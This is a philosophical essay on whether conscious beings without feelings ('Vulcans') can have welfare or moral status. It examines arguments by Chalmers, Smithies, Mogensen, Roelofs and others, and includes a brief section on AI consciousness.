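Chalmers rejects the theory that desire requires feeling. A Vulcan astronomer might compile a catalogue of stars, believe that the catalogue is important, divide the work into stages, and get up each night to do whatever it thinks will move the work forward. Chalmers argues that desires normally work this way, so it is hard to deny that the astronomer has one. He adds that people do many mundane things without any feeling about them.

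The mundane cases are weaker evidence than they seem. A man may feel nothing as he takes out the rubbish, but he does it because the kitchen would otherwise stink and he would hate that. His motive still depends on a feeling he would otherwise have, while the astronomer's motive can't depend on feeling at all.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a motive is possible. David Hume held that motivation requires "passions", which seems to mean that it requires feeling, though he also wrote of "cool passions". Immanuel Kant said in a lecture that rational beings without pleasure and displeasure would know objects "without being moved by them", and that everything would be the same to them. Chalmers reports both remarks, though Kant's directly contradicts his position.

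His positive account uses Melinda Vadas's 1984 distinction between affective and non-affective desires. He calls affective desires "Humean" and non-affective ones "Kantian", though he admits that the labels probably misdescribe both philosophers. Someone might have a Humean desire for a fine meal because she will enjoy it, and a Kantian desire to advance science because she judges it important. Vulcans have only Kantian desires, which he considers about as morally significant as Humean ones.

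Chalmers lists Heathwood among the philosophers who use this distinction, but Heathwood draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He holds that only genuine attraction counts towards welfare. If attraction is a feeling, the astronomer could want to finish its catalogue and get no benefit from doing so. So even if Vulcans have desires, we need a further argument to show that fulfilling them is good for Vulcans.

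Opponents may also say that a Vulcan doesn't really care about its projects. Chalmers answers that Vulcans say they value things and live accordingly. One could define caring so that it requires feeling, but what Vulcans do would still be a kind of valuing. A commenter on Mogensen's *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, which ties desire to affect, similarly says that people's goals, views about what is best for them and detached moral judgements all seem to count as desires or preferences.

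However, people are not always motivated to do what they judge worthwhile. De Kenessey desperately wanted to get out of bed and presumably thought it worth doing, but he did not get up. A non-affective desire has to include motivation as well as judgement, and his case does not show whether that motivation comes from feeling or from something else that depression damages.

### What wanting and liking can prove

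Chalmers uses Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking to argue that motivation doesn't have to come from feeling. Neuroscientists argue that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems and that each can occur without the other. If so, he reasons, a being can be motivated without affect. It is then hard to see why it couldn't be motivated without even the capacity for affect.

The last step of the argument goes beyond the experiments. Changing dopamine made rodents work harder or less hard for food without visibly changing how much they liked it, but all these animals could like sweet things. The results show that motivation and pleasure can vary separately in a creature that has both, but not that a creature that had never liked anything would pursue anything. Motivation might still need a capacity for pleasure to develop in the first place.

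The astronomer's wanting also differs from wanting in Berridge's sense, which is a pull towards a reward. The astronomer acts on a judgement that its work is important, and the rodent experiments did not test such judgements.

The human cases don't fill the gap in the argument. The closest is the man who had learned to avoid burns by attending to a tingling. He resembles a Vulcan only in that he acted on the tingling even though it had never felt unpleasant to him. Nothing suggests that he lacked other feelings, and he may well have dreaded injury. LD's inertia doesn't fill the gap either, since his brain damage may have weakened feeling and motivation separately.

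The research therefore counts against the idea that pleasure must accompany every motivated act, but it doesn't settle whether a being that never had the capacity to feel could be motivated at all. Chalmers claims only that this is possible in principle. His claim hardly depends on the rodent research, because there is no obvious contradiction in a being that ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking. However, a zombie could also fit that description, which is a problem for using it to explain what a Vulcan is.

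### What would be bad for the astronomer

Suppose a rival deletes the catalogue after the astronomer has worked on it for thirty years. The astronomer isn't upset, but it judges the loss to be serious and starts again. A hedonist has to say that nothing bad has happened to the astronomer.

Chalmers rejects hedonism because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give a person a lifetime of convincing but false experiences. One of two people with the same experiences could still be worse off because she is deceived or because her desires are unfulfilled. Chalmers doesn't choose between a desire theory, an objective list and a mixture of the two. A desire theorist who counts non-affective desires can say that the deletion frustrated the astronomer's main desire, and a list theorist can say that it destroyed an achievement.

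But Nozick's example concerns people who can feel. It shows that feeling isn't the only thing that matters in their lives, which leaves open whether anything would matter in the life of a being that can't feel. Knowledge and success might matter only in the lives of beings that can.

Chalmers himself accepts a view with this structure, but his requirement is consciousness. He suggests that consciousness makes it possible for satisfied desires, knowledge and friendship to have value for someone, because things are genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being. As an optional addition, he proposes that consciousness puts a being in direct contact with some part of reality, a relation philosophers call acquaintance. Without this contact, he thinks, nothing would be anything *to* the being, so nothing could be valuable to it.

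He calls this explanation speculative. An opponent can give an almost identical explanation in which things are meaningful only to a being that can feel good or bad about them. One has to go back to the cases to choose between these requirements.

Chalmers says that his intuitions about moral status are often clearer than his intuitions about welfare, and that he uses them as a guide to welfare. It seems to him that killing the Vulcan astronomer would wrong it, which suggests that things can go badly for it. Readers who don't share that judgement get little independent reason from him to think that a Vulcan can be harmed.

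### Roelofs's middle position

Roelofs agrees with Chalmers that affective sentientism leaves out too much, but doesn't think that consciousness of any kind is enough for moral status. Roelofs's alternative is motivational sentientism, on which a being has moral status if and only if it can have motivating consciousness. *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* (Roelofs and Kuske 2024) defines motivating consciousness as any conscious state that provides or presents reasons for action. Pain qualifies because it gives someone with a burning hand a reason to pull away. The astronomer's conviction that its catalogue matters can also qualify.

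"Motivation" here requires that a prospect seem attractive, or an action seem called for, from the being's own point of view. An experience that merely causes movement doesn't count. The experience of a flash of light, for example, may make someone blink without presenting any reason to blink. Roelofs thinks reasons matter because other people can take them on. A being that sees a reason to finish its catalogue could sincerely ask for help, and someone else could then help for the being's sake.

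Shepherd sets out Roelofs's argument as three premises:

1. A being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests.
2. A being's interests must be able to motivate it.
3. The sort of motivation involved in having interests requires consciousness.

The second premise is a form of the resonance constraint. Together, the premises are meant to include humans and Vulcans but exclude zombies and any conscious being that never sees a reason to do anything.

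Motivational sentientism has a sensible consequence for the woman with the record. In her last stage she sees no reason to do anything, but on this view her moral status depends on what she is capable of. She keeps that status for as long as the capacity survives, even if she has no desires left for anyone to satisfy.

Motivational sentientism also limits how widely we have to extend moral concern. Roelofs and Kuske consider panpsychism, the theory that even the most basic physical things are conscious. If any consciousness is enough for moral status, panpsychists have to grant some to electrons. On motivational sentientism, they have to do so only if electrons have experiences that present reasons for action. Electrons repel one another, but that alone doesn't show that they have such experiences.

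### Pure thinkers

Chalmers finds motivational sentientism much more tenable than affective sentientism, but he worries it still excludes too many beings. He imagines pure thinkers, who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no senses, no feelings and no motivation to act. They resemble the medieval philosopher Avicenna's flying man and Descartes's pure intellects. Chalmers thinks killing one would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human.

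He sees an obvious reply, which is that thinking is itself something a being does. A thinker working through a proof presumably wants to reach the end, or at least sees a reason to take the next step. It would then have motivating consciousness after all, and Roelofs could include it among the beings that matter morally.

To avoid this reply, he has to remove the desire to think and leave only a brute disposition to think, so that thoughts simply come. He admits it isn't clear whether such a being is possible. He also considers an extreme version of Strawson's Weather Watchers, beings who observe the weather but can't act. A Watcher that perceived without thinking would also have no motivation to think, but he is not confident it would have more than partial moral status.

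The example is less convincing when the thinker has no goals, which is the case Chalmers needs. Stopping a mathematician halfway through a proof seems harmful because the mathematician was trying to finish. If theorems merely occur to a mind that isn't trying to do anything, as a tune can get stuck in someone's head, it is much less clear what the mind loses when they stop. One could answer that understanding mathematics is good for the thinker whether or not the thinker cares about it. That conflicts with the resonance constraint, which Chalmers is inclined to reject and Roelofs accepts, so their disagreement about pure thinkers may stem from their disagreement about the constraint.

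Chalmers is at least somewhat attracted to the view that any kind of consciousness gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full moral status, though neither claim seems obvious to him. He notes that evidence of conscious thought in animals would make the second claim harder to accept, since many people would hesitate to give those animals the same moral status as humans.

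### From Vulcans to zombies

Affective sentientists can easily explain why consciousness matters, since the way agony feels makes it bad. Shepherd asks what could explain the value of consciousness that feels neither good nor bad. He argues that the most promising answers also apply to beings without consciousness.

Chalmers has said that Vulcans have rich conscious lives, so perhaps the richness matters. Shepherd tests this with Andrew Lee's example of a creature whose only experience is of slight brightness. Lee and Shepherd both think this experience has no value in itself. If colours, sounds and textures without valence are also each worthless alone, it is hard to see why enough of them together would be valuable. Shepherd also imagines a piece of laboratory-grown brain tissue that responds to light and has a stream of vivid visual experiences. It might be interesting, even beautiful,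 but he doubts that it would have any more interests than a plant.

Birch instead argues that a Vulcan has interests because it can reflect on and endorse its goals, and that consciousness raises its moral status because it experiences their success or failure. Shepherd asks why registering success or failure has to be conscious. A zombie astronomer would also register that its catalogue was gone and change its plans. And consciously registering an ordinary fact, such as that the sun is setting, doesn't seem valuable.

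Shepherd thinks acquaintance is the best option, particularly with things that are themselves valuable. But many philosophers believe that people are acquainted only with their own experiences. On one strict test, you are acquainted with a thing only if you can't doubt that it exists and can rule out every sceptical scenario in which it doesn't. A friend and a sunset both fail this test, because you might be dreaming. A Vulcan would then be acquainted with few valuable things, which for Shepherd might include the loss of self in deep meditation and the experience of performing an action perfectly. These might give its life some value, but probably not enough to put it on a level with a human.

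If contact with valuable things is what matters, it is unclear why the contact has to be conscious. Shepherd thinks that a zombie could know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and plan accordingly. And if Vulcans impress us because they are agents with goals of their own, zombies seem to be such agents too. Roelofs's third premise would then be false, because a zombie could have the motivation that interests require.

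Roelofs's reply is that empathy with a zombie is always a mistake, since zombies claim to feel things they don't. Shepherd answers with a zombie version of a Vulcan that makes no false claims about its experience and asks others to consider only its goals, values and plans. He finds no good reason why we would owe empathy to the conscious Vulcan but not to the zombie one.

Kagan reaches a similar conclusion about robots. He imagines a scientist about to dissect a small robot while its mother pleads for its life, and he has no doubt that going ahead would be wrong, even though neither robot is sentient. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel objects that words like "desperately" and "angry" imply the feelings that the robots are supposed to lack. Kriegel has a point about that story, but his objection doesn't answer Shepherd's question about the zombie Vulcan, which doesn't plead.

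Others have questioned the importance of consciousness on different grounds. Delon's *Agential value* argues that agents can be welfare subjects without being sentient. Kammerer's *Ethics without sentience* argues that if the mind is entirely material, consciousness probably has no special moral significance.

Chalmers is willing to suppose that zombies have non-affective desires. He has the intuition that such desires are enough for moral status in a conscious being, but he has no matching intuition about zombies and says his views about them are unsettled. Shepherd sets aside as ad hoc the idea that consciousness and agency matter only in combination. That seems too quick, because two things can have an effect together that neither has alone. But the idea does lack an account of what consciousness contributes when it doesn't feel good or bad. Chalmers suggests that things are meaningful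 only to a conscious being, which comes close to restating his intuition.

Shepherd's argument challenges anyone who thinks Vulcans matter for their own sake, but it doesn't determine how they should respond. If Vulcans and zombies either both matter or both don't, one can accept either conclusion, and Smithies argues that neither matters. For someone who finds it incredible that a being with no experience could matter for its own sake, Shepherd's argument gives a reason to doubt that Vulcans do.

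### Animals and AI systems

Chalmers expects his view to make little difference to animals, because feeling seems to be among the oldest kinds of consciousness in evolution. If insects are conscious at all, they very plausibly feel pain, while sponges, which probably can't feel pain, have no nervous system and so are unlikely to be conscious. He expects a larger difference for AI systems, which he thinks may become conscious before they can feel. According to *AI and Consciousness*, in 2023 he put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. If affective sentientism were widely accepted, people would treat conscious systems without feeling as tools, and might build them that way on purpose to avoid causing suffering. If Chalmers is right, this could be a moral catastrophe. McClelland (2026) thinks that questions about AI consciousness are intractable, and proposes that developers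 instead ask a question he considers tractable, whether a system has states that would be valenced experiences if it were conscious. Chalmers, however, finds little agreement about what affect in an AI system would consist of. Even a perfect version of McClelland's test would identify no moral concern about an artificial Vulcan. That is the right result if only feeling matters, but on Chalmers's view the Vulcan may matter as much as a human.

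## The argument that Vulcans cannot be harmed

Suppose again that a rival deletes the catalogue that the Vulcan astronomer spent thirty years compiling. On Smithies's view, this is not bad for the astronomer, and killing the astronomer would not have been bad for it either. People who hoped to use the catalogue may still be worse off.

Smithies believes that zombies don't matter for their own sake, and Chalmers leans the same way. But Smithies thinks this needs an explanation, and that a good explanation will cover Vulcans too. His argument, in the version published in 2025, has five steps:

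1. A being is a welfare subject only if it wants some things for their own sake, or has similar attitudes, such as being pleased about something.
2. These attitudes give the being justifying reasons to act.
3. They do so only by disposing the being to feel pleasure or displeasure.
4. A Vulcan is not disposed to feel pleasure or displeasure about anything.
5. So a Vulcan is not a welfare subject, and nothing is good or bad for it.

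Smithies also assumes that all and only welfare subjects have moral status, so he concludes that Vulcans have none.

In philosophy, an intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. A justifying reason makes an action sensible given the person's evidence, though other reasons may outweigh it. Someone who wants gin has such a reason to order some, even if the barman has secretly filled the bottle with petrol.

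The earlier draft, *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, differs from the published version in two ways. Smithies writes of affective rather than hedonic consciousness, and says that desires justify action by disposing people to feel attraction or aversion. Vulcans are not welfare subjects in either version, but the draft requires a welfare subject to have desires, whereas the published version allows for a primitive creature that feels pleasure but desires nothing.

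The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks Vulcans can be harmed has to reject at least one premise. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to reject the claim that a welfare subject must want or care about something, and strongly inclined to reject the claim that only feeling can turn a desire into a reason.

### The Blob

The claim that a welfare subject must want or care about something is a version of the resonance constraint. Smithies supports it with an imaginary creature called the Blob, which drifts on the ocean floor. The Blob can't move itself, but it is conscious. It sees red things and thinks they are red. It doesn't care whether there are red things nearby or whether it goes on existing.

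It is hard to see how anyone could benefit the Blob. Moving red objects closer or taking them away would leave it no better or worse off. Smithies concludes that people could damage or destroy a Blob, as they could a plant or a machine, but could not harm or wrong it. The Blob is conscious but has no feelings, so it counts as a Vulcan on Chalmers's definition.

Smithies takes the resonance constraint from the philosopher Peter Railton, who found it intolerable to suppose that something could be good for a person without engaging him at all. Nothing is good or bad for a stone, because nothing matters to it, and Smithies thinks the same is true of the Blob. Hedonists and desire theorists can both accept the constraint. So can an objective-list theorist, as long as everything on the list involves caring about something, as friendship does. But nobody who accepts the constraint can say that consciousness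 is good for a being that is indifferent to everything.

Destroying the Blob would take away its consciousness, which many people consider valuable in itself. Smithies replies that something can be valuable without being good *for* anyone. He borrows an example from G. E. Moore, who imagined two worlds that nobody will ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth. The beautiful world seems better, but it isn't better for anybody. Similarly, a universe with a conscious Blob might be more wonderful than one without, even if the Blob gains nothing from being conscious.

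Smithies also uses a case from Andrew Lee, in which a creature's only experience is pain. Suppose that being conscious is worth *c* to the creature and that the pain costs it *d*. The value of its life to the creature is then

*c − d*

This is positive whenever the pain is mild enough that *d* is smaller than *c*. A creature that experienced only mild pain would then have a life worth living, which Smithies finds implausible. Someone who thinks *c* is tiny could accept this result fairly easily, because it would apply only to barely unpleasant pains.

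People seem to value their own consciousness. The philosopher Charles Siewert observes that many of us would refuse an operation that removed all our experience and left our behaviour unchanged. Smithies would refuse it too, but his reason is that he would lose the pleasures of drinking wine and thinking about philosophy. If an accident were going to leave him in a permanent coma, he wouldn't care whether he experienced nothing or just a tune going round in his head.

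Chalmers is less sure that blobs matter than that Vulcans with projects do. He is least sure about a simple blob that has only occasional experiences of brightness, and more confident about one that can consciously think, as Smithies's can.

Chalmers also thinks that consciousness can be good for a being that has no attitude towards it, which contradicts Railton's resonance constraint. But the blob might satisfy the constraint anyway, he adds, because the constraint takes into account what a person would find attractive if they were rational and aware. Chalmers suspects that a sufficiently rational blob would find its experience attractive.

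This last suggestion is not very convincing. The Blob can't be attracted to anything, so a version of it that found its experience attractive would have a capacity that the Blob lacks. By the same reasoning, a stone would have a good of its own, because we can imagine what it would like if it had a mind.

But Chalmers can accept that the Blob has no moral status and still hold that the astronomer does. If blobs don't matter, he says, he would restrict moral status to beings that can feel, think or act consciously. Someone with firmer doubts about thinking blobs could exclude them too and, like Roelofs, count only beings that consciously see reasons to act. The Blob is a good counterexample to the view that any kind of consciousness makes a being a welfare subject. But it has no goals that anyone could frustrate, so Smithies needs the rest of his argument to show that the astronomer can't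 be harmed.

### The man who turns on radios

The astronomer gets up every night to work on its catalogue, so it seems to want to finish the catalogue. On one standard theory, associated with Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is just to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this theory Vulcans have desires, but so do zombies, which can behave in the same ways. Smithies therefore rejects the theory, using an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn.

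Quinn imagines being in a strange state that makes him try to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear anything. Smithies adds details to make clear that this isn't a reflex. The imagined man acts on his beliefs, and he wouldn't press the button if he thought it would set off a bomb. But turning on a radio gives him no pleasure, a silent radio doesn't bother him, and he feels nothing when he imagines turning one on.

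Quinn and Smithies agree that the man has no reason to turn on radios, even when he would lose nothing by it. His state explains why he presses the button, but it doesn't make pressing it sensible. Smithies infers that the man doesn't really desire to turn on radios, because an intrinsic desire would have given him a reason. Smithies also thinks the man is no better off when he succeeds.

On Smithies's account, the man lacks a certain kind of feeling. When people want something for its own sake, they are disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of it. Someone who walks a long way in the hot sun to buy beer may not enjoy the thought of the walk, but she enjoys the thought of the beer. That feeling gives her a reason to get the beer, and so a reason to walk. Reasons of this kind needn't be selfish. A mother who is pleased by the thought of her son doing well has a reason to help him, and she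 can do it entirely for his sake.

Smithies has another reason for tying welfare to justification rather than motivation. David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain doesn't motivate him to try to stop it. The pain is surely still bad for him. A being can therefore have a welfare without being motivated to protect it, and can be motivated, like the man with the radios, to do something that does it no good.

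Chalmers makes two replies. He is inclined to say that the man does want to turn on radios and has some reason to, though perhaps not a very good one. This is hard to believe if it means that his friends could do him a small kindness by leaving radios that are switched off around the house. His other reply is much stronger. The astronomer isn't like this man, because it works on the catalogue believing that the catalogue is important, and it could give a sensible explanation of why it gets up at night.

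Quinn's own explanation of the case supports Chalmers here. In Quinn's view, the man lacked the thought that his behaviour led to something good. A Vulcan can have that thought, so Smithies has to show that having it is not enough.

### Whether a belief can justify action

Smithies gives two arguments against Quinn's diagnosis. The first is that people can have reasons without believing that what they want is good. Small children and animals act sensibly on their desires without any idea of value. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he should turn Jim in, and Smithies, following Nomy Arpaly, thinks Huck acts rationally. This may well be right, but it doesn't affect the astronomer example, because beliefs about value could still supply reasons even if people can also have reasons without them.

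The other argument is a dilemma. Suppose the man with the radios comes to believe, on no evidence, that turning them on is valuable. If the belief is unjustified, it can't justify what he does. If it is justified, it has to rest on some further reason, and Smithies says it then only passes on the justification it gets from that reason. Justification therefore can't start with a belief about value, but it can start with a feeling, because someone who is pleased about a thing for its own sake needs no further reason to be pleased.

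Chalmers points out that the same argument would apply to mathematics. A mathematician's belief in a theorem may rest on other beliefs, which rest on others again. Philosophers have several familiar accounts of how such a chain can end. Some beliefs may be justified without support from others, intuitions may justify them, or beliefs may justify one another by fitting together. Chalmers sees no reason why beliefs about value couldn't be justified in the same ways.

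In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) also rejects the dilemma, although he agrees with Smithies that a being without feelings has no welfare. He finds the objection strange coming from Smithies, who has argued elsewhere that believing something is some evidence that it is true. Mogensen adds that perception, intuition or other people's testimony might justify beliefs about value, and that Smithies gives no argument that only feeling can. In his view, both feelings and beliefs about value can make an action sensible.

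The objection about passing on justification is also weaker than it sounds. A driver's only justification for believing that a bridge is safe may be an engineer's report, but it is still sensible for her to drive across. If the astronomer has good grounds for thinking its catalogue important, its work is sensible too, wherever those grounds came from. Smithies would need to show that the grounds for a belief about value must ultimately include feelings. Some philosophers hold that people learn what is valuable through feeling, but a Vulcan might learn this from beings who can feel, as a colour-blind person can learn from others which tomatoes are ripe.

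So Chalmers has the stronger case here. But people can have good reasons to do things that don't benefit them, so it doesn't follow that completing the catalogue would be good for the astronomer. Smithies allows that morality might give people reasons that have nothing to do with their desires. A man who visits a tiresome uncle purely out of duty has a reason to go but may gain nothing from it. Smithies can therefore retreat to the claim that Vulcans have no self-interested reasons. The argument then depends less on what makes action sensible and more on what makes success good for whoever succeeds.

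### Pursuit and attraction

Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. Suppose that you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You pretend to be full, your friend eats it, and you never regret your choice. You plainly gave something up for your friend. But if wanting is just a matter of what you choose, you got what you wanted most, and a desire theory implies that the outcome was good for you. Heathwood explains the sacrifice by saying that you were attracted to eating the slice and merely chose to let it go.

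Heathwood makes the same point with the example of a man giving up smoking. For a month the man craves cigarettes but never has one, because he is determined to stop. Every day he does what he most wants to do, in the sense of "wants" that his choices reveal. But the month is miserable, and he would not want to repeat it. On Heathwood's view, the craving counts towards the man's welfare but the resolve does not.

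Heathwood then considers a being that wants things only in the sense that it is disposed to pursue them. If it tries to win at chess and succeeds, he thinks it gains nothing. He suspects that readers who disagree are picturing Spock, who finds things appealing and even cries. The being he has in mind wins as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does, and it wouldn't mind losing. We can say that winning is good for it in the sense that an oil change is good for a car, but Heathwood gives this sense no moral importance.

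Heathwood's chess player doesn't show whether the astronomer can be harmed, because the chess player has no investment in its goals, whereas the astronomer judges its work important and the loss of the catalogue serious. Heathwood's theory also concerns only which *desires* are relevant to welfare. He notes that even if the chess player gets no benefit from fulfilled desires, knowledge or achievement might still be good for it.

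Pallies (2025), in *Hedonic Subjectivism*, offers a closer test. Eva walks to work through the park because her parents always told her it was better than walking through the city. She believes that these walks are good, and good for her, and she values them. But she has never taken pleasure in them, and she feels no satisfaction after one. Suppose she gradually stops valuing the walks and forgets that she ever did. Pallies can't see that she has lost anything. But a painter who stopped enjoying painting would suffer a real loss, of a kind familiar from depression.

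Eva seems to lose nothing, but there may be other reasons for this. She took her opinion from her parents without thinking about it, and it concerns only her route to work, whereas the astronomer has reflected on its project and organised its life around it. If Eva had spent thirty years restoring the park because she judged it important, it would be harder to say that its destruction couldn't be bad for her. It would also be harder to imagine that she felt nothing about it, which makes this version of the example less reliable as a test.

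Pallies also compares three people collecting rare flowers with equal determination. The first has the usual hopes and disappointments. The second has only sights and sounds, as if watching a film shot from the collector's point of view, and has no interest in the outcome. The third is a Vulcan. Pallies asks what the Vulcan experiences, beyond the sights and sounds, that could make the flowers matter to it. Chalmers could answer that the Vulcan consciously judges that the search is worthwhile and experiences itself as acting on that judgement. This would be a real difference between the Vulcan and the second collector. But if Pallies is right about Eva, it would not make success good for the Vulcan.

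In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen explains Heathwood's notion of attraction as finding a prospect pleasing, looking forward to it or being enthusiastic about it. Mogensen thinks these reactions are all forms of positive affect. On this view, fulfilling a desire benefits someone only if the desire involves a disposition to some positive emotion or similar state. One advantage of the view is that it excludes corporations from the things that can benefit in this way. A corporation such as Samsung has aims and acts on them, but people don't feel sorry for it when it misses a target.

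Mogensen then argues that positive affect may not need to be conscious. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, thirsty people saw subliminal images of happy or angry faces. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they affected how much of a lemon-lime drink people poured and drank. Mogensen takes this as evidence of emotional reactions that the participants could not detect in themselves. If he is right, a being with no conscious pleasure could still have unconscious emotions, and fulfilling its desires could be good for it.

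This would support the view that a Vulcan that lacked only felt pleasure and displeasure could be a welfare subject. Mogensen says that it wouldn't support the same view of a Vulcan without any affect, and Chalmers's Vulcans, who show no anger or joy, seem to be like this. It would also undermine Smithies's explanation of why zombies don't matter, since a zombie with unconscious emotions could be a welfare subject. But the evidence is slight. Mogensen concedes that it is hard to believe the reactions in these experiments affected people's welfare, and there are no comparable experiments with strong emotions.

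In his later paper, Mogensen goes beyond desire theories and argues that most theories of welfare require affect in some way. Hedonism does, and so do many items on objective lists, such as loving relationships and the appreciation of beauty. Even achievement may require it, if achievement takes effort and effort involves some negative feeling.

Knowledge is the hardest case for Mogensen. He suggests that some beings without feelings might have only degrees of confidence and no outright beliefs, in which case they might not have knowledge in the ordinary sense. That might be true of some imaginable beings, but the astronomer knows a great deal about stars. If knowledge is good for whoever has it, whether or not they care about it, then something is good for the astronomer. Mogensen's main defence is that such theories violate the resonance constraint, which he understands to mean that nothing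 can be good for us if we feel nothing about it. A Vulcan feels nothing about anything.

Stated this way, the constraint is already close to the claim that welfare requires feeling. Someone who interprets it as a requirement to care, and who thinks the astronomer cares in its own way, can accept the constraint and reject the conclusion. The pizza and cigarette examples are better evidence against Vulcan welfare, because they show that getting what one has chosen and judged right is often not enough for welfare. But the people in those examples have feelings that conflict with their choices, and a Vulcan has no frustrated craving to count against its success.

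### The person who is still disposed to feel

None of this implies that the depressed woman with the record cannot be harmed. Smithies's condition concerns what a being is disposed to feel, not what it feels at the moment. If depression only masks the woman's disposition to enjoy music, she still has that disposition, even though she won't enjoy any music tonight.

Many patients meet Smithies's condition more directly, because they feel distress, even if only about their own numbness. Smithies sometimes states the condition in terms of pleasure alone, but elsewhere he includes displeasure. He needs to include it, because otherwise a being that could suffer but never enjoy anything would have no welfare, and torturing it would not harm it.

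Depression can produce the reverse of the condition Quinn described. The man with the radios acts without feeling drawn to anything, whereas de Kenessey, stuck in bed, longed to get up but couldn't.

In the last stage of her depression, the woman neither feels nor wants anything. Mogensen discusses a milder case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Stan, a successful city lawyer, judges that it would be good for him to move to a small town near his family and friends, but he is so burnt out that he feels nothing about the prospect. Dorsey thinks Stan still values small-town life, and concludes that valuing doesn't require feeling. Mogensen replies that Stan probably does have a warm feeling for the town, which burnout is masking.

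To test this, Mogensen changes the story so that Stan is full of energy and thrives on the noise of the city. Stan still sincerely believes that a small town would be best for him, but whenever he visits one he becomes glum and struggles to get out of bed. Mogensen thinks that this Stan is wrong about what would be good for him. Both versions of Stan make the same judgement, so the difference must lie in what they are disposed to feel.

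If music would move the woman again once her depression lifted, she resembles the burnt-out Stan and is still a welfare subject by Smithies's standard. This doesn't settle whether a concert tonight would benefit her. Smithies's condition determines only who can have a welfare, not what adds to it, and Tully got no benefit from the lasagne while his taste for it was masked. But because she is a welfare subject, people could harm her while she is numb, for instance by destroying her chance of recovery.

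Under this argument, a patient can be harmed only if she still has the disposition to feel, as nearly all patients probably do. If an illness ever eliminated that disposition, the argument would imply that she could not be harmed, as it does for a Vulcan, unless the possibility of restoring her capacity to feel made a difference.

### Why killing a Vulcan seems monstrous

If nothing can harm a Vulcan, we need to explain why killing one to save an hour's drive seems so wrong. Smithies does so by distinguishing moral status from moral significance. He thinks Vulcans could have moral significance in the way a rainforest does, through their effect on beings with a welfare. This would also explain why Chalmers hesitates to sacrifice a planet of zombies for one chicken, since conscious beings might value the zombies very highly.

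Chalmers replies that a Vulcan's death seems just as serious to him when it affects nobody else. Mogensen similarly imagines someone killing Vulcans to provide treats for hamsters, in a world where no being with feelings values Vulcans. The killing still seems wrong to him.

These replies count heavily against the comparison with a rainforest, at least if we can imagine what they describe. Smithies could also explain the reaction by saying that people confuse humanlike Vulcans with the humans they resemble. Some of the reaction may also come from a general reluctance to destroy remarkable things. Many people would object to destroying Moore's beautiful world, which nobody will ever see, and they could do so without thinking it has moral status. But this reluctance doesn't explain why killing a Vulcan seems to wrong the Vulcan, or why it seems as bad as killing a person.

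### Respect without welfare

Mogensen argues that killing a Vulcan can wrong it even though it has no welfare. He relies on Quinn's distinction between two parts of morality. The morality of humanity concerns the welfare of others, including animals. The morality of respect concerns the authority of rational agents to run their own lives, even when they run them badly. Most human adults come under both, but Mogensen thinks some possible beings come only under the morality of respect.

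Mogensen's example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She can step back from her impulses and decide on reflection what to do. Her judgements about what is worth doing are reasonably accurate and consistent, she understands her situation, and nobody has manipulated her into her values. Mogensen takes these conditions to be enough for autonomy, and none of them is about feeling, so Artemis may be autonomous even if she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain.

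One of his arguments starts from what people owe one another. Suppose your housemate is vegan and you secretly add small amounts of meat to her lentil stew. You wrong her even if the meat improves her health. You also wrong her if she avoids meat for moral reasons unrelated to her own good and you add it only so that she will be strong enough to care for her sick mother. The wrong seems to lie in overriding her decision. If so, it is hard to see why you couldn't wrong Artemis in the same way.

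Mogensen's other argument concerns killing. It is seriously wrong to kill a person painlessly against her wishes, even if her life is so bad that living longer wouldn't raise her lifetime welfare. Except perhaps in extreme cases, it also seems no less wrong to kill someone old or depressed than someone young and happy, although the happy young person would probably lose more. This suggests that the wrongness of killing people doesn't depend mainly on the welfare they lose. Mogensen, following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, attributes it mainly to their autonomy. This explanation also applies to Vulcans, so killing one could be about as serious as killing a human.

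Consciousness alone wouldn't explain this nearly as well. Mogensen imagines an animal fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is a low, muffled tone. He isn't sure it matters any more than an unconscious organism growing beside it, and he thinks any difference would be small. Artemis can govern herself, while this animal and the Blob cannot.

Someone who thinks that morality is entirely about promoting welfare will reject the argument at the start. Others may suspect that people's decisions deserve respect only because people have welfare. The housemate's decision concerns animals, but she could still be upset to find meat in her stew. Mogensen's examples show that our reasons for respecting a decision can go beyond the welfare at stake in it, but they can't directly show that we would still have reason to respect the decisions of someone with no welfare, since everyone we ordinarily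 respect has some.

Zombies also cause a difficulty, because a zombie that could reflect and govern itself as Artemis does would seem to deserve respect too. Mogensen considers whether autonomy matters only in a conscious being, but worries that this resembles a prejudice against the unconscious. He finds it more promising to argue that autonomy requires rationality and that rationality requires consciousness. People with blindsight, a result of brain damage, can often guess correctly whether there is an object in a part of their visual field where they see nothing. But they don't seem to be justified in believing that the object is there, apparently because they have no experience of it. If all justified belief about the world depends on experience in this way, a zombie can't be rational enough to be autonomous. Mogensen regards this conclusion as tentative.

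If this view is correct, Smithies could be right that nothing is good or bad for a Vulcan but wrong that it lacks moral status. A Vulcan's moral claims would still differ from those of a being with a welfare. Mogensen points out that a person who asks for money to buy food has some claim on our help, but one who wants money to give to a church does not, even if the church matters more to that person than food. Claims to help seem to depend on welfare, not just on how highly someone ranks a goal. The astronomer could demand that its rival leave the catalogue alone, but if a fire destroyed the catalogue, the astronomer's neighbours would have no similar duty to help it start again.

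## Feeling that is suppressed, removed or never present

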